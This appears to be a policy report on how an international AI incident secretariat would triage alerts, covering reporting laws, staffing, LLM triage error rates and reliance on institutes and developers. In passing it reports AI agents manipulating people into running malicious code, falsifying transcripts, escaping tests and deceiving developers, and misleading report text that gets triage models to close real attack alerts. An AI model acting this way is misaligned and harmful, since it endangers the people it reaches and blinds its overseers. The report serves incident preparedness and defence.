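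The ten incidents were chosen to cover different kinds of risk, so the share that escalated doesn't show how often real alerts would. At most nine are separate cases, because the propaganda network is also part of the Russian campaign. The paper lists exercises with policymakers and developers as future work. Its test did not involve real duty officers under time pressure, and it had no independent panel to judge which outcomes were right. Annex 2 has had both kinds of study, although the first formal evaluation came only in 2009–10, two or three years after the rules took effect, according to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. Before it opened, an AI secretariat could run a survey similar to Haustein's by sending ten invented alerts to its future officers and comparing their answers.

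### Harms that are small singly and large together

At the peak, Grok users were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate level 2 or 3, which would not escalate at gate 5. Gate 4 is meant to add such cases together, but somebody first has to notice that they are related. A developer can usually recognise incidents that share one of its own components, but it cannot see that three competitors' chatbots have begun to encourage the same delusion.

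The paper concludes that only a central body with data from several developers could make most of the comparisons at gate 4. An international secretariat might do this part of triage better than anyone else if developers sent it their incident records, but at present they have little reason to. The time limits are also a problem for slow campaigns. Investigators linked some of the Russian incidents months or years after they happened, when even the 90-day window had closed, and the scheme has no way to reopen it.

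Adding up the harm works only if the scale can measure it. The scale's upper levels measure deaths, injuries and financial losses better than humiliation or emotional dependence. It also does not weight harm to children more heavily, although researchers found that nearly 10% of the Grok content they recovered depicted minors.

Harms that never stop cause trouble at gate 6. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. They live in many countries, so the condition for escalating is met every week. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest that governments and developers agree on a baseline for such harms and escalate when the rate changes by more than a set amount. Financial regulators treat fraud losses similarly. If the rate rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, about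 240,000 more people would be affected each week, and an officer could spot the change without psychiatric training. Developers would first have to measure the same thing, which they don't yet do.

### What the law requires developers to report

A secretariat might save work by adopting thresholds that developers already have to follow. The European Union and California have the two most developed sets.

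The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific reporting deadlines in days. A separate article sets a general limit of 15 days for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices. But the EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so that article probably has little practical effect yet.

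California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Event | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic |
| Theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it results in death or injury |
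| Loss of control of a model | Depends on the harm | 15 days, if it causes death or injury |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from one of the listed causes |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls | Depends on the harm | 15 days, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| A critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours |

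Gomez and colleagues object that most of these duties begin only after someone has been harmed. A developer in California may know that a thief has copied its weights but never learn that someone used them to injure a person in another country. Under SB 53, it would then have no duty to report the theft. The Code of Practice is better here because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches covers stolen weights and does not mention injury.

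They also object to thresholds that nobody can measure quickly. To decide whether an incident breached duties that protect fundamental rights, a developer would have to list the relevant duties, work out what would breach each one, and look for signs of a breach in its own data. The EU's rules for banks are more practical because they classify a computer failure as major using figures a bank can get from its own records, such as more than 100,000 affected clients or a duration of more than 24 hours.

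A numerical threshold can be easy to check but set at the wrong level. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If a criminal rented a developer's agents and used them to attack hospitals, killing 40 patients, the deaths might not count as a critical safety incident, because the developer would not have lost control of its model or had its weights stolen.

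These deadlines are also too slow for triage. If the developer of the agents in the hospital alert followed the Code, its first report could arrive two to five days after it realised that its model was involved. That report would go to the AI Office in Brussels, and neither law requires the AI Office or the Californian authorities to pass reports to an international body. A secretariat could borrow the definitions to avoid arguing over new ones, but it would need developers to agree to separate deadlines for contacting it.

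### The hospital alert at the eight gates

The scheme starts from an incident that somebody has already detected, so it has no gate for deciding whether a report is true. The duty officer therefore has to authenticate the message and judge its credibility first. Assuming the officer finds the intrusion credible, the gates look like this at 02:00:

| Gate | Answer at 02:00 | What the secretariat lacks |
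|---|---|---|
| 1. AI involved? | Probably, with medium confidence | Nothing needed to continue, but a specialist with the hospitals' logs could raise the confidence |
| 2. Excluded field? | No | Nothing |
| 3. Immediate trigger? | Unknown | The developer's answer, and a specialist to question it |
| 4. Part of a pattern? | Unknown | Other developers' incident records, and a specialist to compare causes |
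| 5. Severe harm? | Unknown | A list of the systems the agents can reach, and someone who knows what those systems do on a ward |
| 6. Harm in two countries, or spreading? | Yes, if two countries confirm harm | Nothing if they do, otherwise a specialist in how the agents spread |
| 7. Permanent damage that affects other countries? | Unknown | Specialists in restoring the systems and in who depends on them |
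| 8. Near miss? | Only if the hospitals stop the agents before they do harm | Knowledge of weaknesses in other developers' systems |

A generalist can always judge gate 2 from the available data, and can sometimes judge gates 1 and 6 the same way. The other five gates need a specialist or missing data.

The result of Gate 3 depends especially on its wording. It applies when the developer lacks a *confirmed* ability to intervene, and at 02:00 nobody will have confirmed this yet. Taken literally, the rule requires the officer to escalate whenever the developer doesn't answer the phone. It also requires escalating every incident involving an open-weight model, because the developer can't shut down copies that other people run. In the case of the coding agent that attacked a maintainer, Gomez and colleagues decided that the developer could still intervene. That may well be right, but they were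 guessing, because nobody had identified the model or its operator.

A specialist would ask the developer whether it has stopped the agents, then ask the hospitals whether the intruders' activity has stopped. If the developer says it revoked the agents' access at 02:40 but the hospitals still see commands arriving at 03:00, either the shutdown failed or the intruding agents belong to someone else.

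Gate 6 is the easiest for a small staff to apply. If a second country confirms harm at 06:00, the officer can escalate the alert without knowing anything about AI. But member states would have to agree beforehand whether an intruder who has only looked around a system has done harm. If they count reading patients' records as harm, the officer can escalate as soon as two hospitals find that the agents opened them, but if they require damage, the officer may have to wait until equipment fails in two countries.

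Even perfect answers at every gate would not rank two escalated alerts. On the same night, another developer might report the theft of its weights, which escalates at gate 3. The scheme includes a measure of how much harm is irreversible, but the officer can assess only part of it in time. It may become clear within hours whether anyone can halt the process, but judging whether the technical damage can be repaired can take weeks or months. Gomez and colleagues advise starting from the worst case and lowering the estimate as evidence arrives, which is sensible for one alert but doesn't help the officer compare two. Patients could die in the hospitals and nobody can recall copied weights, so both alerts start at or near the top of the scale. The officer would probably call the hospitals first because the agents are still spreading, but none of the eight gates covers urgency.

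## How many people would round-the-clock triage take?

At 02:00, the duty officer lacks the specialist or the data needed for five of the eight gates, so the secretariat has to decide who should work overnight and who should be on call.

A year has 8,760 hours. An employer pays a person on a 40-hour week for 2,080 of them, but 30 days of leave, 10 public holidays and 14 days of training and sickness leave about 1,650 hours of work. A desk that is never empty therefore takes

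8,760 / 1,650 ≈ 5.3 people

The assumed number of days off doesn't change the result much. If each person worked 1,500 hours a year, the desk would take 5.8 people, and at 1,800 hours it would take 4.9. A half-hour handover at each of three daily shift changes adds about 0.3. In practice the secretariat would hire six people to keep one on duty at all times. It could spread them over three offices in different time zones so that nobody worked nights, but each office would then have only two people, and one illness could leave the desk empty for eight hours.

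### Which specialists, and which to share

An AI desk would need at least five specialisms.

| Specialism | A question for it | Could another body supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour and evaluation | Is the agent acting against its instructions, and has the shutdown worked? | Hardly, because few people outside developers and national AI institutes can answer |
| Cyber forensics | How did the intruders get into the hospitals, and are they still there? | Partly, from national cyber response teams |
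| Computing infrastructure | Which machines run the agents, and what else stops if the owner turns them off? | Partly, from cloud providers, which know their own systems best |
| Biology and chemistry | Would a model's instructions for making a toxin work? | Largely, from WHO and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| Law and liaison | May a hospital hand over logs that contain patients' data, and who in the ministry can decide? | The law, yes, but the secretariat needs its own contacts in governments |

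A toxin specialist might have only a few hours of relevant work a week, which doesn't justify hiring 5.3 of them. Model behaviour is the hardest specialism to borrow. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines what governments could do in an AI crisis without special preparation. It found that existing institutions could partly cope with biological and cyber scenarios but could do much less if a developer lost control of a model. The result is tentative because the team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities it listed, each at most twice, and it rated governments rather than secretariats.

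A list of specialisms can also have gaps. Buglova's *Emergency Preparedness and Response Programmes* gives five on-call roles at the IAEA, none for earthquakes or floods. The slides are apparently from the centre's early years. By 2011 the IAEA had an on-call specialist in external events, and on 11 March that specialist told the emergency response manager about the earthquake off Japan.

### Desks or a rota

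To keep four specialists awake at all hours, as many as the IAEA keeps on call, the secretariat would need about 21 people (4 × 5.3). Most of them would spend most of their night shifts waiting for an alert.

The alternative is an on-call rota. With a manager and a public information officer added to the five specialisms, the desk has seven roles. If each person is on call one week in six, the rota needs 7 × 6 = 42 names. That is twice as many people as the four desks need, but most of them have other jobs and the rota takes little of their time. If each role produces five hours of work a week and each person trains for 40 hours a year, the total is

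7 × 5 × 52 + 42 × 40 = 3,500 hours

which is about two people's working year.

| Arrangement | Names | Working time, in full-time staff | Awake at 02:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist desk | 6 | 5.3 | One generalist |
| Four specialist desks | 21 | 21 | Four specialists |
| Seven on-call roles | 42 | 2 | Nobody, until a phone rings |
| One generalist desk and seven on-call roles | 48 | 7 | One generalist, who can wake seven others |

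The drawback of a rota is delay. According to a timeline from the IAEA (2021), the earthquake struck Japan at 05:46 UTC and the on-call manager heard about it at 06:42. By then the tsunami had reached Fukushima Daiichi. The centre first spoke to Japan's nuclear regulator at 07:21, sent its first message to member states at 08:06 and declared full response at 08:20, more than two and a half hours after the earthquake. An officer already at a desk might have saved some of the first 56 minutes. For the hospital alert, one generalist desk backed by a rota looks like the best value, because the officer can authenticate the message and phone the hospitals while a forensics specialist gets online.

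### A week's work

So far the arithmetic covers only being available. Nobody seems to have published a workload for an AI desk, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 40 alerts a week need triage, slightly more than WHO categorised in the busiest of its three published weeks. If each takes 3 hours, including calls and notes, and 4 of them need a deeper assessment of 60 hours, the weekly total is

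40 × 3 + 4 × 60 = 360 hours

A person who works 1,650 hours a year averages about 32 a week, so 360 hours of work a week takes roughly 11 people. Keeping the desk occupied takes 168 hours a week, or just over 5 people, and they could do 120 of the 360 hours, the triage, during their shifts. The other 240 hours would take 7.5 more people, for a total of about 13.

Two-thirds of the work comes from the four deeper assessments. If the number of alerts doubled but the number of deeper assessments stayed the same, the secretariat would need about 4 more people. If the number of deeper assessments doubled, it would need 7.5 more. The threshold member states set for a deeper assessment will therefore affect staffing more than the number of alerts will.

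Averages also hide the waiting. An officer with 120 hours of triage in a 168-hour week is busy 71% of the time. If alerts arrive at random and the officer finishes each one before starting the next, queueing theory gives an average wait of

(0.71 × 3) / (2 × (1 − 0.71)) ≈ 3.7 hours

before anyone looks at a new alert. Agents could enter several more hospitals in that time. The officer should instead interrupt other work to spend ten minutes on each new alert, and let the ones that can wait do so. Deeper assessments will bunch up too. If they arise at random at an average of four a week, the secretariat can expect eight or more in two or three weeks of the year, and each of those weeks would bring at least 240 extra hours of work.

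### When one event takes everyone

A large event requires far more people than these numbers allow for. After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA kept its centre in full response mode for 54 days, with 230 staff working in shifts, and the centre did not return to normal until 21 December 2011. According to Kaiser's *Ceaseless vigilance*, the shifts lasted 12 hours.

Suppose the hospital alert grows into an emergency that needs ten people at work around the clock, or 1,680 staff hours a week. Eleven staff working 60 hours each, including weekends, would supply 660. The secretariat would need 28 people at that pace, and none would have time for the other 40 alerts that arrive each week. An emergency as long as the IAEA's full response would take 12,960 staff hours in less than two months, which is nearly eight years of work for one person.

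Hiring 28 people in case this happens would be wasteful, since most would have little to do in an ordinary week. The secretariat needs people who do other work until it calls them.

### A reserve without a large organisation

The IAEA draws its reserve from staff in other departments. It employs roughly 2,500 people, many of them nuclear engineers, radiation specialists and inspectors, so a reserve of 200 is about 8% of its staff. The reservists work under the same confidentiality rules, mostly in the same city, and the agency can take them off other work the same day. Their yearly training includes full-scale exercises.

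At that rate, an AI secretariat with 100 staff could supply only eight people. It could probably supply more, because a larger share of a specialised body's staff would qualify. If 60% could serve, it would need 70 staff to fill a rota of 42. But those 70 would need useful work between emergencies, such as writing guidance, training national officials and running exercises, and member states would have to be willing to pay for it. A secretariat of 20 could not run the seven-role rota for long, because each person would be on call more than one week in three.

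Putting the desk inside an existing UN agency would help fill some roles, because the agency would already have lawyers, press officers, and guards who can answer a phone at night. But it would probably have few people who can read an AI agent's transcript, because no UN agency trains or tests advanced models on a large scale.

The secretariat could also fill its reserve with outsiders from universities, companies and governments. They would be useful for an ordinary deeper assessment, but many would be unavailable in a major emergency. If three-quarters of a 42-name reserve work for governments or developers that need them on the same night, about ten people are left, enough to staff one shift.

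### Screening by software

Software has long helped health agencies with the reading. WHO's screening system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), started in 2017. It collects articles from news media, official websites and other monitoring services, and sorts them by subject. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS every day from June to October 2023.

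EIOS collected 99,945 articles in those five months, about 650 a day. Eight trained staff picked out 2,844 signals that met the agency's criteria, checked them against official statements and other sources, and recorded 425 events that might threaten South Korea. With EIOS, the staff didn't have to search for articles, but they still had to judge them. At one minute per article, the first reading alone would take almost 11 hours a day.

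The agency found eight of the events an average of 20 days (range 5 to 41) before WHO officially posted them. That is a good result, but the comparison overstates the software's lead, because WHO posts an event only after verifying it and deciding to publish. WHO's own staff may have known about some of the eight just as early. The Korean staff learned of seven other events from WHO. WHO also posted five that the Korean staff did not count as events, perhaps because they posed little threat to South Korea.

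WHO's Africa office has since built a browser extension that uses AI to highlight likely alerts among the articles, according to the September newsletter of EIOS (2025), which gives no error rates.

### How often language models get it wrong

Computer security teams, whose monitoring systems also produce far more alerts than analysts can read, have published error rates for a similar job. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 25 security incidents and 135 alerts, along with the files needed to judge them. Newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did much better than older ones, but still had a lot of room for improvement.

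On an alert desk, a model would also have to work out which records to look for. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded company network. Of these, 225 came from an attack. The model could search the network's records before deciding whether to close an alert or send it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising its work, and with each one the model closed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

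The model often closed an alert because a search had found nothing, even when it had searched in the wrong place. Asking it to review its own answer made its decisions less accurate. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three copies of the model. One gathers evidence and proposes a decision, another challenges the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and the third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than sending it to an analyst. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11.

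In the earlier example of 5,000 alerts, of which 100 are true, a system with these error rates would pass on about 97 true alerts and 58 false ones. Staff would need 465 hours to triage those at three hours each, compared with 15,000 hours for all 5,000. The software would cost about $550.

The software would also close three true alerts, and the secretariat would have trouble finding out. If staff reread 100 of the roughly 4,850 closed alerts at random, they would have about a 6% chance of finding any of the three. A better check is to add invented alerts to the queue and count how many the software closes.

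An AI desk would probably not do as well as that system. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from two kinds of automated probing of websites. The system missed all three alerts from another kind of scan and one of the two that showed an intruder gaining administrator rights, which may be more serious than a scan. It also had one searchable archive, whereas several organisations hold the evidence about the hospital alert and may not share it.

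A newer model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a large technology company and had two of Google's models sort the alerts. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, 12 were missing from the analysts' queue with Gemini 4 and 17 with a smaller model.

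Fixed rules limiting which alerts the model may close reduce these losses. In Canale's complete system, 102 of 127 detected attacks went to analysts whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, though it lost four in a repeat on new simulated data. The system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of other types. That is a serious weakness for an AI desk, because the worst AI emergency may well be of a kind nobody has seen.

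### Can models judge severity?

AI incident reports are closer to what the desk would read, but the tests on them are small. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts and eight models classified ten incidents. The experts agreed only weakly on how severe the harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several models matched the experts' final joint ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard.

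On another scale, the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict. After the team rewrote the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught up with the experts, but on the same ten incidents the team had used to improve the wording. Across all the versions tested, 57% of the errors on this scale put the risk too low. When asked again, the models repeated their own answer 69% to 94% of the time, depending on the model.

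Estimating how many people an event has harmed is also hard. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search a public incident database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching reports for 2025 and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, about an 11-fold range. A secretariat could use a model's severity ratings to decide which alerts an officer reads first, but it shouldn't close an alert because a model rated it minor.

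In the workload example, suppose software halves the time for triage and cuts a quarter from each deeper assessment by searching logs and drafting timelines. The week's work would fall from 360 hours to 240, and the staff needed from 11 people to 7.5. A permanently occupied desk would still take 5.3 people. Software could replace the night desk by waking an on-call officer when an alert looks serious, much as the guards in Vienna do, but then any alert it wrongly closed at 02:00 would wait at least until morning.

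### Models from the companies concerned

The most capable models come from the companies that the alerts will be about. A secretariat that used OpenAI's model to sort alerts might have to ask it about OpenAI's agents. The company could withdraw access, and could see the questions unless the contract and the technical set-up prevented it. The model's safety filters might also block evidence of an attack, as those of commercial models did when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems.

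Open-weight models that the secretariat runs on its own machines avoid most of this. Tsegai and colleagues tested five in their redesigned system on 300 of the alerts. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, did as well as GPT-4.1. The other four did worse, and one caught only 9% of the attack alerts, so the secretariat would have to test each model before trusting it. According to Canale, reserving a suitable processor costs about $190 for two days, or roughly $35,000 a year, much less than a specialist's salary.

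Some governments will distrust even an open-weight model if it was made in China or the United States, so the secretariat could use several models from different developers. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models from different developers classify 6,639 incidents separately, and used their disagreements to mark doubtful cases. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

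A triage team can also depend on suppliers for its sources. EIOS lost access to new ProMED posts when ProMED began charging for subscriptions, according to another EIOS newsletter (2025). ProMED had carried one of WHO's first signals about Wuhan.

### Reports written to mislead

Anyone who can send the desk an alert can also word it to influence the software. A hacker might try to get a true alert closed, or a hoaxer might try to get a false one escalated. In Canale's tests, misleading text in the reports made the models close more alerts about real attacks. Fixed rules reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

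The complete system performed better. Canale had an attacker try to hide seven attacks from it, and all seven stayed in the analysts' queue because each had also set off alerts that the attacker could not alter. A secretariat can get similar protection by limiting which reports the software may close. Messages from registered contact points and any report of stolen weights or loss of control should always go to a person. If two unconnected senders describe the same event, the software should not be able to close either report.

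These rules would protect the hospital alert, which came from a contact point. They would do less for a lone employee who writes anonymously and describes the problem so cautiously that the software doesn't recognise a loss of control. Staff would still have to read those messages. At 10 minutes each, 100 messages a week would take about 17 hours.

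## Could the secretariat rely on national institutes, outside evaluators and developers?

Software and a small night desk can sort alerts, but they cannot see what is happening inside the company whose agents may be in the hospital networks. The duty officer needs help with that from national AI institutes, the developer itself, or outside evaluators, which are independent organisations that test AI models and investigate what they have done. Who is awake also matters, because 02:00 UTC is the middle of the night in London and Brussels but 10:00 in Beijing and Singapore.

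### National AI institutes

An institute that has tested a model knows what the model can do and how agents built on it tend to behave. Within an hour or two of the hospital alert, its staff could say whether the developer's agents are capable of such an intrusion and whether they have done anything similar in tests. They could also read the hospitals' logs, and they probably know whom to call at the developer. But testing a model before release does not show an institute what agents built on it are doing months later. The institute would have to ask the developer for records of that activity, as the secretariat would, though it has a better chance of getting them.

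| Institute | Staff | Money | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Voluntary, often before release |
| US centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | No public figure known | $10 million a year | Tests new American models before release |
| EU AI Office | About 125 in 2025, for all its work | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand access by law |
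| China's CnAISDA | No public figure known | No public figure known | Through its member institutions |

Mint's *AI oversight*, which gives the £66 million figure, says AISI is the best-funded government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra £120 million. The same budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will "investigate and respond to rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Once running, that unit may be a better place to send the hospital alert than AISI's testers.

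AISI's access depends on the goodwill of developers and the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not provide Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some US organisations. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The British AI minister said in October that his government had since worked with the White House "to retain access", according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. A secretariat that relied on AISI alone could lose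 its best source of advice because of a dispute between two governments.

AISI has shown that it can reconstruct what an agent did, though the agent was its own. On 4 August 2026 it published an incident report on 122 test runs. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* describes how an agent in a cybersecurity test researched the background of an open-source software maintainer. The agent then created fake accounts to make it seem to have supporters, and messaged real people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site, before publishing the report. GitHub suspended the agent's account, and the two organisations worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the affected users.

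A secretariat would want something close to this done for the hospitals. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, but a duty officer does not need to know that to send a warning. The case also shows that a testing institute can cause an emergency. AISI had given the agent internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards to see how capable it was. If the agents in the hospitals came from an AISI test, the secretariat would be asking AISI to judge an emergency it had caused.

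The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report from November 2026, calls it tiny and puts its budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The centre has had no permanent leader since its last director resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research.

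Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money. It might also help in an emergency, because staff would be closer to officials who can put pressure on a developer. But foreign governments would find it hard to treat the centre's findings as technical advice rather than as the position of the US government.

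Unlike the others, the EU AI Office has a legal power to demand documents and access to a model, and has been able to enforce such demands since August 2026. It can also consult a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who may warn it on their own initiative about a dangerous model. Formal demands suit an investigation better than a first judgement, because they give a company time to respond. The law also requires the office to protect trade secrets, so it might be able to share its conclusion with the secretariat but not the evidence.

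China has no single institute like AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of research institutions formed in 2025, presents itself as the counterpart to the foreign institutes. The government's emergency procedures are more developed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes national guidelines that divide AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies on how to monitor, respond and review. According to the paper, China's rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. China's national cyber response team, CNCERT, would probably be more useful than CnAISDA for an intrusion like the one in the hospitals.

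### What their network can do, and who is outside it

Several institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, until recently called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network runs joint tests of models and publishes agreed testing methods. This work would help in an emergency because institutes that test agents in the same way can compare results quickly. But the network is not known to have a duty officer, a shared system for confidential logs, or a rule that obliges one member to help another overnight.

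The network would still be worth calling, because its founding members include Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, where 02:00 UTC falls within working hours. Staff there may never have tested the developer's newest model, but they could start reading the hospitals' logs while it is still night in London.

Most states have no institute. The network began in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. If the EU's AI Office counts for all 27 EU states, the ten members cover 35 of the UN's 193 states. China and India have their own bodies, and a few other states may too, so roughly 150 states have none.

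Even the better-prepared states are weak at handling incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, used public information to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border notification and joint exercises were also lagging. The 24 countries are not a random sample, and the World Internet Conference warns against drawing conclusions about others, but the countries left out are unlikely to be much better prepared on average.

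In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That could help a state with hospitals under attack and nobody to read the logs. But emergencies tend to coincide. When Burnham made the offer, his government was investigating a cyberattack on its work and pensions ministry that appeared to involve AI. He also said that the UK had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the agents had reached British hospitals too, AISI would help those first.

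### Developers

The secretariat will have to call the developer in any serious case, but an honest answer could bring the company lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. The company's staff may also sincerely underestimate the problem, as OpenAI's did in June 2026 when they allowed a suspicious test to continue.

The secretariat could limit this conflict of interest by asking developers for facts instead of judgements. A developer asked "Is this serious?" can give a reassuring answer that nobody can check. The secretariat could instead ask, "Do these five addresses appear in your logs for the last 48 hours?" The answer would be yes or no, and other records might later show that it was false. The secretariat could agree a short list of factual questions with each large developer in advance, along with a telephone number that someone answers at any hour and a target of 30 minutes for a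 first reply.

No developer seems to have promised an international body anything like this. In September 2026, the heads of leading American AI companies signed the White House accord with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to stop their tools from unintentionally hacking into systems. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* adds that the commitments are voluntary and also cover the companies' own tests and board oversight. An audit can improve a company's controls, but a duty officer couldn't use it to find out what happened an hour ago.

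The other promise made that month could be more useful. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could check the hospitals' addresses within minutes and would not depend on the company for a salary. This would help only if the contract let the evaluator search live records at night and tell the secretariat the result without waiting for the company's lawyers. Neither company is known to have had such an arrangement working by early December.

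Developers have done more to notify victims after incidents. By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, TechRadar reports, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed incidents too. This shows that a developer can trace the affected parties once it looks for them. But OpenAI took 84 days to give notice about the Medicare portal, and when a developer notifies each victim separately, nobody outside the company knows the full extent of the activity.

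Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, and another five signed an updated version in July 2025. They pledged to test models throughout their use and to deal with security weaknesses promptly. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but did not publish the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. Without those results, a foreign secretariat would have little to check the company's answer against if someone made an accusation about its agents.

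Developers also face growing legal duties to report incidents, but only to national or local authorities. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state. The US government's new Super Intelligence Force, whose work includes reviewing how companies report breaches and hacks, has 120 days to make recommendations. If that period runs from the force's announcement on 4 October, the recommendations are due at the start of February. Requiring companies to copy such reports to an international secretariat would add very little to their work, but the US government has shown no sign of wanting such a requirement.

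A company's managers can also be wrong about what their staff know. The experts convened by The Future Society recommended that companies give employees a protected way to raise concerns outside the normal chain of command, and that the law let employees report hazards to the authorities despite confidentiality agreements. If the secretariat could receive such reports, an engineer who saw hospital addresses in the logs could tell it even if the company's official reply was that it had found nothing.

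### Outside evaluators

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best recent example of what outside evaluators can do. OpenAI gave transcripts from one week of its agents' work to three researchers from the two groups, both American research non-profits. The researchers studied what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they cooperated, and published their conclusions under their own names.

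The outside reviewers were independent enough to contradict the company about the agents' motive. They also noticed that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, which a reader looking only for what happened in the attack could easily have missed. A secretariat with nobody who can read transcripts would benefit a lot from such reviewers.

The secretariat could not get such an analysis in a few hours, though. The investigators published their report 37 days after OpenAI learned that its agents were probably responsible. Some of that time presumably went on writing and editing 91 pages. A duty officer would need only two sentences, which experienced investigators could probably provide within a day once they had the transcripts, but getting the transcripts could take longer.

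The company also decided what the investigators could look at, so they could not check its account of the warnings before that week. A developer that controls access can leave the worst evidence outside the agreed period without lying. For the hospital alert, the secretariat should therefore choose the period and the search terms itself, or let the evaluator choose them.

Evaluators have interests of their own. METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but like any evaluator it depends on their cooperation for access to unreleased models. A group that embarrassed a developer might find the next model harder to get. Commercial testing firms also depend on developers for income, and they can be involved in the incident. TechRadar reports that the Israeli firm Irregular was evaluating the agents that broke out in several of the 2026 cases. Irregular would not have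 been an independent source of advice for the secretariat on those cases.

### How nuclear and health agencies borrow experts

The secretariat could prepare for these problems by signing up experts before it needs them, as the IAEA and WHO do. The IAEA's assistance network, RANET, lists help that governments can offer. WHO's Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) consists mostly of institutions, such as public health agencies, laboratories, universities and charities.

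| | RANET | GOARN |
|---|---|---|
| Who joins | States, which register experts and equipment | More than 250 institutions and networks |
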